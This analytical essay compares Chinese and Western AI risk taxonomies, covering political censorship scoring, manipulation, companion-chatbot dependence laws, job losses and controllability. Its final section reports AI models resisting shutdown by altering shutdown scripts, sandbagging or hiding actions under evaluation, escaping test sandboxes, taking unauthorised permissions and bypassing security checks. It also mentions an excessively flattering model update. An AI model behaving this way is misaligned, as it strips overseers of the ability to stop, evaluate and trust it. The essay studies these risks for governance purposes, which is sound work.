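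The states that appear as wrongdoers in these documents are foreign. Framework 3.0 accuses "certain countries" of using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off others' supplies of chips and software. The cognitive warfare entry likewise covers the risk of one country interfering in another.

Framework 1.0 comes closest to addressing domestic state abuse where it advises government departments, along with other users in sensitive fields, to assess the long-term effects of AI before adopting it and to avoid abusing the technology. A biased police algorithm could also fall under the general entry on bias. TC260 therefore covers domestic state abuse only within broader provisions, if at all. Other law covers part of it, but TC260 does not treat it separately, as it does robots and agents.

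### The American neutrality order

President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

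The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, which most people would agree was inaccurate. But it also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that a model should not incorporate. Researchers study and dispute both. The comparison with China is fair on this point, because classing these concepts as dogma settles a political argument before testing begins.

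The order's reach is much narrower. It covers federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office mainly asks vendors for documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and for a way to report bad answers. The guidance sets no keyword list or pass mark. A company that fails to comply can lose a contract and may have to pay for removing its system, but it can still sell the model to everyone else.

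That could change what private customers get, because developers may prefer to maintain one version for all customers. The pressure would come through the market, though, and the First Amendment would be an obstacle to a general licensing rule based on political views.

### How CAISI scored DeepSeek and Kimi

The Action Plan that preceded the order also required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that the State and Commerce Departments were already using standard questions in Chinese and English to compare models' answers with Beijing's talking points.

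In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The political part used 190 open questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

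The underlying rates are low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. DeepSeek's rate is therefore roughly twice that of the American models in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the answers came from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

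That December, CAISI published a similar test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It defined its "CCP alignment score" as the share of party talking points on each question that the model agrees with, averaged across all questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528, and 7% in English. Its scores were very low in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI expanded both the questions and the talking points between testing DeepSeek and Kimi, and warns that their scores of 12% and 26% aren't directly comparable. The increase may therefore not reflect a rapid deterioration.

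CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it captures propaganda better than refusals, and a user might reasonably care about both. A model that refused every question would repeat no talking points and presumably score close to zero, although Pan and Xu would rate it as the most heavily censored of all. Ozerov's version lets readers choose whether to count a refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China, or exclude it.

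Ozerov's definition relies on an openly political standard. It counts an answer as leaning towards China if the answer repeats official positions, favours government authority, or presents the Chinese government positively from a liberal-democratic point of view. CAISI's first report used a more defensible standard, counting narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading, but a US agency still chose which narratives to look for, and all of them were Chinese.

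The category has not become standard. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported on capability and cost but gave no alignment score. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still raised the concern, warning in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that companies adopting a Chinese model also bring in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". The concern extends beyond answers about Tiananmen to the assumptions that shape how a model does ordinary work. Ozerov found small cases of this, in which models doing routine tasks, including OpenAI's latest image model, added official wording that implies Taiwan is part of China.

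The American government therefore now tracks political content, but mainly as a buyer of AI and a rival of China. An American company can still release a model that scores badly on CAISI's test or fails the neutrality principles, whereas a Chinese company risks being unable to launch a public chatbot that fails on the corresponding Chinese entries.

### Censorship or harm

Colville objects to calling the Chinese entries safety categories. He regards them as political control, and he considers some of what the Chinese state calls safe to be fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies. On this view, putting "harming the national image" in a table next to fraud and privacy gives censorship undeserved respectability.

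A defender of the Chinese list could reply that every such list protects some political order. The EU's protects democracy and fundamental rights, which are also political commitments. Some Western laws also closely resemble the Chinese entries. Germany's criminal code prohibits maliciously disparaging the state or its flag, and a 1940 American statute makes it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government.

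The reply is right that neutrality does not separate the lists, but it leaves out how courts apply those laws. Since 1969 the US Supreme Court has allowed punishment for advocating lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to provoke it imminently and is likely to succeed. German judges read their provision narrowly because the constitution protects harsh criticism of the state. Liu Xiaobo's essays, and a chatbot's accurate summary of them, would have been legal in either country.

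Colville's objection is strongest against the three entries about the state, at least as companies and testers seem to apply them, and much weaker against the entries on terrorism and ethnic hatred in the same group. A comparison of taxonomies still has to count all of these entries as named harms, because Chinese companies must treat them that way. Western lists deliberately leave out peaceful criticism of the state, and adding it would remove a protection they are meant to preserve.

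The same reasoning explains an omission on the Chinese side. Colville cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who warns of a catastrophic risk that authoritarian governments could use AI to "manipulate information flows" and shape public opinion. A Chinese standard could hardly list that as a harm, since companies have to do some of it to comply with the first three entries.

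## Cognitive and ethical harms

Chinese lists class the steering of public opinion as a "cognitive" risk, and at first classed changes to work as an "ethical" one. Western lists rarely use either heading, but most of the harms under them have Western counterparts. These usually protect individuals and often apply only to serious damage. The harms that most clearly lack a Western counterpart are a state's own influence over opinion and changing attitudes to having children.

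### What "cognitive" covers

The cognitive domain in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has two entries. The first concerns information cocoons, in which people see only what fits their profile. The term comes from the United States, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it in his 2006 book *Infotopia*. The entry also mentions analysing "mainstream public awareness", so it covers systems that track public mood as well as individual tastes.

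The second entry, cognitive warfare, includes terrorist and extremist material as well as fake news and foreign interference. It also includes social media bots that gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power", meaning influence over what people discuss and in what terms.

The two entries mix harms to a person, a public and a state. A chatbot that talks a lonely pensioner into a worthless investment harms one person's judgement. Hundreds of invented articles about a bank's collapse harm the public's shared knowledge, because even readers who doubt the articles can no longer easily tell whether the bank is sound. A foreign bot network that gets a country talking about a real corruption case weakens the government's influence over opinion, though the public may end up better informed.

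TC260 separates these harms better in its countermeasures than in its entries. It calls for detecting untruthful output and for stopping the abuse of systems that work out a user's identity, preferences and "personal mindset" from their queries. It also calls for research into detecting AI-made content, as a defence against cognitive warfare.

| Harm | Where Framework 1.0 has it | Closest Western entries |
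|---|---|---|
| To a person's judgement | Information cocoons | The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques; NIST's Human-AI Configuration |
| To a public's shared knowledge | Fake news, within cognitive warfare | NIST's Information Integrity; harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice |
| To a state's influence over opinion | "Discourse power" and agenda-setting, within cognitive warfare | None for the influence itself; some documents cover foreign propaganda |

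At least among the main lists, therefore, only the Chinese ones track the harm in the last row, a government's loss of control over the agenda. American officials do worry about foreign narratives, but no American or European list counts this loss of control as a harm in itself.

The EU's AI Act has no entry for information cocoons, but other EU law covers the harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch personalised recommendations off.

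### Western definitions of manipulation

A system breaks the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques only if all of these are true:

1. It uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. These appreciably weaken someone's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

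The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can break it without intending harm. A parallel ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. The investment chatbot would probably break at least one of these rules if the pensioner lost his savings. A shopping assistant that flattered him into buying a €20 kettle would break neither, because the harm is too small.

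The Code of Practice instead defines "harmful manipulation" as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, which excludes the manipulation of one pensioner. The Code also covers what a model is capable of, so a provider must assess the risk even if nobody has yet used the model this way.

Google DeepMind has a similar threshold, which Flynn and colleagues describe as covering models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" over a series of conversations. This must happen in a context the company has identified as high-stakes, and the extra harm must be severe in scale. The company says the threshold applies its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

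NIST's Human-AI Configuration category covers harms that can occur without a manipulator, such as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because the software is usually right. The two Chinese entries from 2024 both involve someone who profiles, steers or attacks, so NIST's list at the time covered this kind of everyday over-reliance more completely.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a persuasion threshold too. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model rated "medium" could write about as persuasively as a typical newspaper article, and one rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium in 2024 because its text, though not its voice, narrowly reached that level.

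The second version, in April 2025, dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would rely on its ban on political manipulation, investigations of influence campaigns, and work to label the origin of content.

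The argument is consistent, and a tricked voter is a different problem from a new pathogen. But the criteria largely determine the result. Harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations is hard to measure and not instantaneous, so it would be unlikely to qualify even if the total were very large. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later, which suggests that two companies with similar evidence can reasonably disagree about the category.

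Later that April, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering without anyone misusing it. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could encourage emotional over-reliance, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releases. OpenAI therefore still tracks one form of influence over users, but treats it as an ordinary product-safety problem and sets no threshold for it in its frontier framework.

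### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these harms to classify. Users choose the service, often enjoy it, and may know that they are talking to a machine. The chatbot may not make any false statements for a tester to find. A single reply such as "I missed you" is harmless in most conversations, and any damage comes from months of such replies.

There is still little evidence on how common unhealthy dependence is. Mugglehead, a business news site, reports that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 cites OpenAI data showing signs of it in about 0.15% of users. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released its figures, so this share would be about 1.2 million people.

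*给"AI陪伴"划定安全边界* (*People's Daily* overseas edition, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, in which over 60% had used AI and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. A survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Both surveys measured use, which is little evidence of harm, since a child who tells a chatbot about a bad day may also tell a friend.

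*我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on American regulation, discusses two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. In the case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined in 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let product liability claims proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided who was responsible. In the other case, the family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI responds that he had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT and had bypassed its safeguards.

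### Who named dependence first

- In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally fragile people.
- In July 2023 China's Interim Measures required providers of generative AI to guard against minors' over-reliance or addiction.
- In July 2024 NIST listed "emotional entanglement" in its generative AI profile.
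- In September 2025 TC260 named emotional dependence in Framework 2.0. The first edition had no entry for it.
- In November 2025 New York's law on AI companions took effect, followed by California's in January 2026.
- In July 2026 China's rules on human-like AI took effect.

Whether China regulated AI companions first depends on what counts. An Italian regulator acted earliest, but against one company. Of the three, China had the first general rule, though it covered only minors. American states were the first to pass laws specifically about companions. Zhang Ying (2026), in the legal commentary *从"功能漂移"到"成本倒逼"*, says China's new rules moved ahead of broad American regulation, while Xin and colleagues say New York and California led the way worldwide. The dates support Xin and colleagues, though the Chinese rules go further.

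### China's rules on human-like AI

The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025. Five agencies, including the CAC and the ministry for industry, issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, tutoring and research tools that don't involve such interaction.

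The draft had a looser definition that did not require continuing interaction. It would also have banned providers from imitating an older user's relatives. The final rules ban virtual relatives and partners for minors and encourage companion services for the elderly. Regulators evidently had to weigh the danger of simulated relatives against the loneliness of older people whose children live far away.

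Article 8 contains seven bans. As Economic Information Daily (2026) sets out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, the first repeats the familiar prohibition on content that threatens the state. Others concern encouraging self-harm, verbal abuse and coaxing secrets out of users. The two that matter most here forbid providers to:

- flatter users excessively, or induce emotional dependence or addiction, in ways that damage their real relationships
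- use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests

The second closely resembles the AI Act's ban but does not require *significant* harm, so it might cover the €20 kettle.

According to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026), providers also may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction a goal of the service. They must be able to warn of over-dependence, and if a user shows signs of it, they must tell the user through a pop-up or something equally noticeable that the content comes from AI. They must also remind users of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. They may not use sensitive personal information from the conversations for training without the user's separate consent.

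Larger services must submit a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator. The thresholds are one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！*).

Some effects were visible within weeks. *People's Daily* found that apps including EVE and MoMood had begun to require real names, identity numbers and an emergency contact from adults, and that some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The newspaper does not dwell on the privacy risk these protections create. People now confide in services that can identify them, in a country where some of what they say could count as a political offence.

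### American states and the EU

| | China | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it is AI | Required, with extra warnings at signs of dependence | At the start and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | Required unless obvious |
| Breaks | Reminder every two hours | No separate duty | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No specific duty |
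| Suicide risk | Crisis intervention system | Detect it and refer users to help | The same aim, plus published procedures and annual reports | No specific duty |
| Designing for dependence | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Banned only if it meets the test for manipulation |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 for other services | No separate rule | Limits on sexual content | Separate ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age |
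| Main enforcement | Regulators | State attorney general | Lawsuits by people harmed | National authorities |

A 35-year-old man who spends five hours every night with an AI companion that pleads with him not to log off would get different protections in different jurisdictions. In China, he should get two reminders of how long he has been using it and a warning that he seems dependent, and the pleading may be illegal. In New York, he would be told at the start, and again three hours later, that he was talking to a machine. California's law would require a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. In the EU, whether the pleading was illegal would depend on whether it distorted his decisions and caused significant harm.

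An early version of California's bill went further, restricting unpredictable rewards, a technique familiar from slot machines, and other features meant to increase use. Legislators removed these restrictions before passing it. Xin and colleagues attribute the cuts in both states to bargaining between technology companies and regulators. They also criticise the assumption that a properly informed user will choose sensibly, because a companion can wear down the judgement that disclosure relies on. This objection is strong for heavy users in distress but weaker for the great majority of users.

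California's law also lets people harmed by a breach sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Chinese rules put less emphasis on such private lawsuits. New York relies on its attorney general, who can seek daily fines that go to a suicide prevention fund.

The EU has no law specifically on AI companions, but in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission gives a companion app that fosters attachment and addiction-like behaviour as an example of how manipulation can cause psychological harm. The same year, Italy fined Replika's developer €5 million under data protection law. The European Parliament has called in a non-binding resolution for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

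Chinese and Western taxonomies both track dependence as a harm, but of the four sets of rules in the table, only China's directly prohibit designing a service to make adults emotionally dependent.

That duty may be hard to enforce. Zhang points out that the rules cover a particular type of service, but general assistants can come to play the same role. The lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, concerns ChatGPT, which most people would call an assistant. A provider could argue that its product doesn't offer continuing emotional interaction, even though some users use it that way. California's definition depends more on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, so it probably covers general chatbots more easily.

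It is also unclear how a regulator would recognise excessive flattery. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, told *People's Daily* that pop-ups and a children's mode do not prove a platform has done its duty, and that product design matters more. GB/T 45654 gives little help because its main test scores individual answers and its 31 risks do not include emotional dependence, which at best falls under the entry on harm to people's health.

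TC260's Framework 3.0 lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of human-robot interaction, along with people mistaking robots for humans and robots overstepping physical boundaries. A care robot that lifts someone out of bed and comforts them raises these problems together, and a chatbot law would not address the physical ones.

### What "ethical" means

The Chinese word for ethics, *lunli* (伦理), originally referred to the proper ordering of human relationships. That helps explain why TC260's ethics domain contained so much that a Western reader would classify as economics or sociology. Its 2024 entry on the social order covered how AI changes industries and people's views on "employment, fertility, and education".

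Having children is the item with no counterpart in the main American, European or company lists. TC260 does not explain how AI would change people's views, but China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and the government has made raising the birth rate a priority. A technology that made marriage or children seem less necessary would work against that policy. The entry also treats the change of view itself as the risk, whatever the reasons for it. A list organised around individual rights could hardly count a woman's decision not to have children as a harm, because she has a right to make it.

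The two sides cover education more evenly, but they focus on different harms. Sheehan and Singer quote Framework 2.0 on the risk that relying on AI could erode people's "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". The AI Act concentrates on fair treatment by institutions. It classifies systems that decide admissions or grade students as high-risk, and it bars schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. A pupil who gets perfect marks by having a chatbot write every essay has not been treated unfairly under the Act, but this is the kind of case that concerns TC260. NIST's over-reliance could cover it, but only as part of a broader category.

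Framework 2.0 also covers scientific ethics in the narrower sense that Western readers would expect, warning that AI makes sensitive biological and genetic information more widely accessible. Western documents mostly treat this concern under biological weapons, while research ethics and data protection law cover the rest.

### How the wording on work changed

The first framework's language on work is vague. It mentions "tremendous changes in production tools and relations", a phrase from Marxist economics, and changing *views* on employment, which could be read as a concern that young people no longer want factory jobs. The technical measures for the ethics domain cover discrimination and emergency controls but include no help for people who lose their jobs.

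A year later, TC260 was much plainer about job losses. It treated them as a separate risk, among the derivative risks, and warned that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" (quoted in Sheehan and Singer). The third edition keeps the derivative class, and Wen Yuheng gave employment and ethics as examples of it when speaking to CCTV News (央视新闻) in 2026.

Even the clearer version describes labour from the government's point of view. It measures effects on labour as a factor of production and on social stability, and treats workers mainly as a large group that might become poorer or restless. The concern may still be sincere, and this view probably makes it more durable, since a government that fears unrest has its own reason to care about unemployment.

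President Biden's order of October 2023 was earlier and more specific. It said employers should not use AI in ways that worsen job quality, monitor workers unduly or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. It also commissioned a report on the labour market and directed the Department of Labor to write principles for employers. Unlike the quoted Chinese wording, the order covers people who keep their jobs but are closely timed by software.

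Since the order's repeal, Washington has mostly handled AI's effects on workers as economic policy. The 2025 Action Plan proposed more training and a research hub at the Department of Labor to study those effects. NIST's generative AI profile mentions labour markets once, as an example of effects too broad for any single system, and gives them no category. The United States therefore fits the grade "covered by other law", if "law" is read loosely to include policy.

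Six AI companies signed a joint safety commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026, with layers of internal control, external audit and board oversight. In the Chinese-language paper *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, Boston University researchers Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026) object that the commitment mainly addresses dangers such as cyberattack and biological harm and does not mention jobs or the distribution of income. They suggest studying a levy on firms that replace workers with AI on a large scale, to fund unemployment support, training and pensions. They would calculate the levy from changes in profit, value added and payroll, because they consider counting AI agents too crude.

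Their criticism is accurate, but a safety commitment may be a poor place to address the problem. A lab can test whether its model helps make a pathogen, but no test before release can show how many junior copywriters other firms will stop hiring.

Evidence that AI harms employment is limited so far. The International AI Safety Report found no overall effect on employment levels but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing, according to The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*. The report also has a section on "risks to human autonomy", which covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. This is close to the first harm in the Chinese cognitive domain, which suggests that the idea is also used outside the Chinese taxonomy under a different name.

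### Rights and social order

European law mostly turns ethical problems into legal claims individuals can bring. If a biased program rejects a job application, the applicant may have a case against the employer. But graduates have no case when an employer stops hiring them because AI does their work, though the combined effect could be far larger. Lists of rights tend to omit this kind of harm, but the Chinese list includes it.

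The Chinese approach has the opposite weakness. A government can use an entry about social order to decide what to monitor, but individuals must rely on other law to claim anything for themselves. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators decided that a company could not lawfully dismiss a map-data collector merely because AI had taken over his work. He won under ordinary labour law, which does not depend on an AI taxonomy.

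The contrast is also less complete than "rights against order" implies. The Code of Practice tells providers to consider risks to society as a whole, and TC260 lists discrimination in its ethics domain. The main difference remains despite these exceptions. The US government named harm to workers before China did, but among the governments' current general lists of AI risks, only China's has a clear entry for job losses.

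### Ethics review and the power to mobilise opinion

China also uses "ethics" to mean a review that can take place before a product exists. Under measures that took effect in December 2023, organisations working on AI must set up a science-ethics committee if their research involves sensitive ethical questions. The committee reviews a project before it starts and must have at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, ethics and law.

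For a short list of activities, the committee's approval is not enough. A government department must also convene outside experts to check the decision. Three items on the list concern AI:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings that endanger safety or health

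If a university wants to build a model that predicts which posts will bring people together around a cause, its committee examines the plan and, if satisfied, passes it to the authorities for a second review by experts. Once the work has begun, the committee must review it at least every six months, twice as often as for ordinary projects. Projects can skip the expert review if they already need an official approval that takes ethics into account. A 2025 draft of AI-specific ethics rules kept the same three items.

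The rules on human-like AI extend this further into commercial products by requiring providers of companion services to have a system for ethics review. A companion that talks to millions of people every night could fall under either of the first two items.

Western ethics review starts with the people taking part in the research. In April 2025 it emerged that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum to test whether they changed people's minds. The scandal was about consent, because the researchers hadn't told the users. If every user had agreed to take part, an American or European ethics board would have had much less to object to, even if the research had produced a highly effective tool for changing political opinions. The Chinese list would still require expert review, because that requirement depends on what the system can do to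 the public.

The nearest Western equivalent is therefore the Code's duty to assess harmful manipulation, which falls outside research ethics. Both cover a model that deceives voters on a large scale, but only the Chinese category covers one that helps tenants organise a peaceful rent strike by giving them accurate information, since this can mobilise opinion without manipulating anyone.

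## Controllability and loss of control

Chinese and Western lists both cover AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), has a broader meaning. It can describe a system that people can stop, a technology that the state can govern, or a supply chain that foreign governments cannot cut. Chinese officials who promise "controllable" AI often don't say which they mean.

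### What should be controllable, and by whom

A system can be controllable in some ways but not others. If a Chinese hospital uses an American model over the internet, staff can switch it off, but Chinese regulators can't inspect it and the American supplier can withdraw it overnight. A Chinese model running on Chinese chips would solve both problems, yet it might still copy itself to another server when an engineer tried to shut it down.

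Framework 3.0 includes all three concerns. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 warns that AI is becoming harder for people to control and interrupt while it runs. The same document calls for a "controllable" regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under the supervision and control of regulators. An entry on supply chains covers dependence on foreign suppliers. It doesn't use the word *kekong*, but Chinese policy usually describes the aim of reducing this dependence as *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable".

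Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, combined two of these aims in an article of September 2026. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the American think tank SCSP (2026), notes that he began with political security, warning that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter management of online information. This danger can arise even when a model does what its user asks, because the model would then be under the user's control but outside the state's. Chen also wanted more research into the chips and software that AI depends on, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

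| Source | What should stay under control | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, box on unexpected behaviour | A running model | Its users and operators |
| Framework 3.0, regulatory sandbox | The risks of new products | Regulators |
| Framework 3.0, supply chain entry | Access to chips, software, tools and services | Chinese industry, without foreign interference |
| GB/T 45654 | What a public chatbot produces | The state, through the provider |
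| Chen's article | Information, and the technology behind AI | The Party and the state |
| Xi Jinping's speeches of 2026 | AI in general | "Humans" |

SCSP asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control", and his speeches allow more than one answer. His 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative was no more specific. It called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, in a passage CAICT quotes at the start of its 2024 report on AI risks.

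The opposite term, *shikong* (失控) or "loss of control", also has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The glossary distinguishes between a machine failing to behave as intended and people losing the ability to manage it. A warehouse robot that leaves its route is not behaving as intended, but a worker can still switch it off. A trading program may follow its rules exactly and still act too fast for anyone to intervene.

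### Supply cut-offs as an AI risk

TC260 lists supply chain risk among the flaws in AI technology, alongside faulty chips and insecure software. It says that restrictions imposed by "certain countries" create barriers to development and may suddenly cut off chips, software, tools or services.

The entry is obviously aimed at the United States, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. The 2024 framework had nearly the same entry but did not mention services. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, which may be one reason services were added.

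An export ban is a foreign government's decision, so it is odd to class it as an inherent flaw in AI. It is also unusual because the harm falls on the AI industry. A cut-off could make AI less safe, for example if a hospital lost a diagnostic service or a company could no longer get security updates. But the entry is about barriers to development, so it looks more like industrial policy than safety. Chen also included foreign restrictions in his account of AI risks, arguing that they hinder innovation.

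NIST's category for value chains and components covers the quality of what suppliers deliver. It applies, for example, when a developer buys unchecked training data and its model then reveals private records. TC260 covers this problem too, in separate entries on data and components. Of the two lists, only TC260's has an entry for supply being cut off, as when the US government bans the sale of a chip to a Chinese laboratory.

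NIST does tell organisations to prepare for failures in high-risk systems from other companies. Those plans could help if a supplier withdrew, but NIST presents them as a way to keep the organisation running and doesn't blame any government. Its 2023 framework also lists supply chains among the things AI might damage, which is nearly the reverse of TC260's concern.

American politicians also worry about foreign suppliers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the domestic semiconductor industry, partly to reduce dependence on Asian factories. Dependence on foreign suppliers is therefore "covered by other law" in the United States, while China names it as an AI risk.

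The Chinese entry is also selective. By October 2026 China had new AI export controls of its own. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, devoted an issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, to them. A foreign company that lost access to Chinese technology could reasonably count China among the "certain countries".

### From self-aware AI to disabled shutdown scripts

TC260's description of loss of control has become more technical with each edition. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out the wording of the first two:

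- In 2024 TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.
- In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was intended to guard against threats to human survival.
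- In 2026 it kept the principle but put the out-of-control behaviour of agents first. It also described misbehaviour by existing models in some detail.

Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Framework 3.0 "explicitly adds loss of control risks", but the earlier editions show that the concern is at least two years older. The main change is that TC260 now has examples.

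The entry on behaviour that departs from expectations covers models that break rules to complete a task. They may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The entry requires neither self-awareness nor a wish for power, so it would cover an agent that deletes a security check because the check slows it down.

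The accompanying box gives three kinds of incident, which TC260 takes from industry reports:

1. Models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish their task.
2. Models recognised that they were under evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment.
3. Models broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores.

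TC260 names no models or testers, but its shutdown example closely matches experiments that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025. In those experiments, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to turn it off. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This weakens the case that the model wanted to survive, but TC260's entry doesn't depend on that claim, because a machine that ignores an unclear stop command is still a problem for the person giving it.

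At least two incidents from 2026 fully or partly fit the third kind. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A Chinese official would therefore be mistaken to read the box as a description of American failures.

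The principle's wording has a political source. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries needed laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later TC260 used almost the same sentence in Framework 3.0. Xi's use of the wording gives the principle more weight inside the Chinese government than a committee of engineers could, but it also makes the sentence weak evidence of what those engineers independently believe.

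In the preface, TC260 says AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

Other Chinese documents are closer to instructions. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. For example, a person should be able to refuse if an agent offers to move a company's savings to another bank.

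### How Western documents define it

The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals as possible sources. TC260's wording is similar, and an engineer could probably use the same test scenarios for both. But the Code makes a model's release depend on the test results, and TC260 sets no comparable condition.

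The labs divide loss of control into misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that might override their operators or resist shutdown, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. The company reviews the safety case, its argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing such a model.

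OpenAI's 2025 framework bases its self-improvement thresholds on a model's effect on research. A model rates "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of "Critical" is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Neither level requires the model to disobey. The worry is that each new model would arrive before people had properly checked the last.

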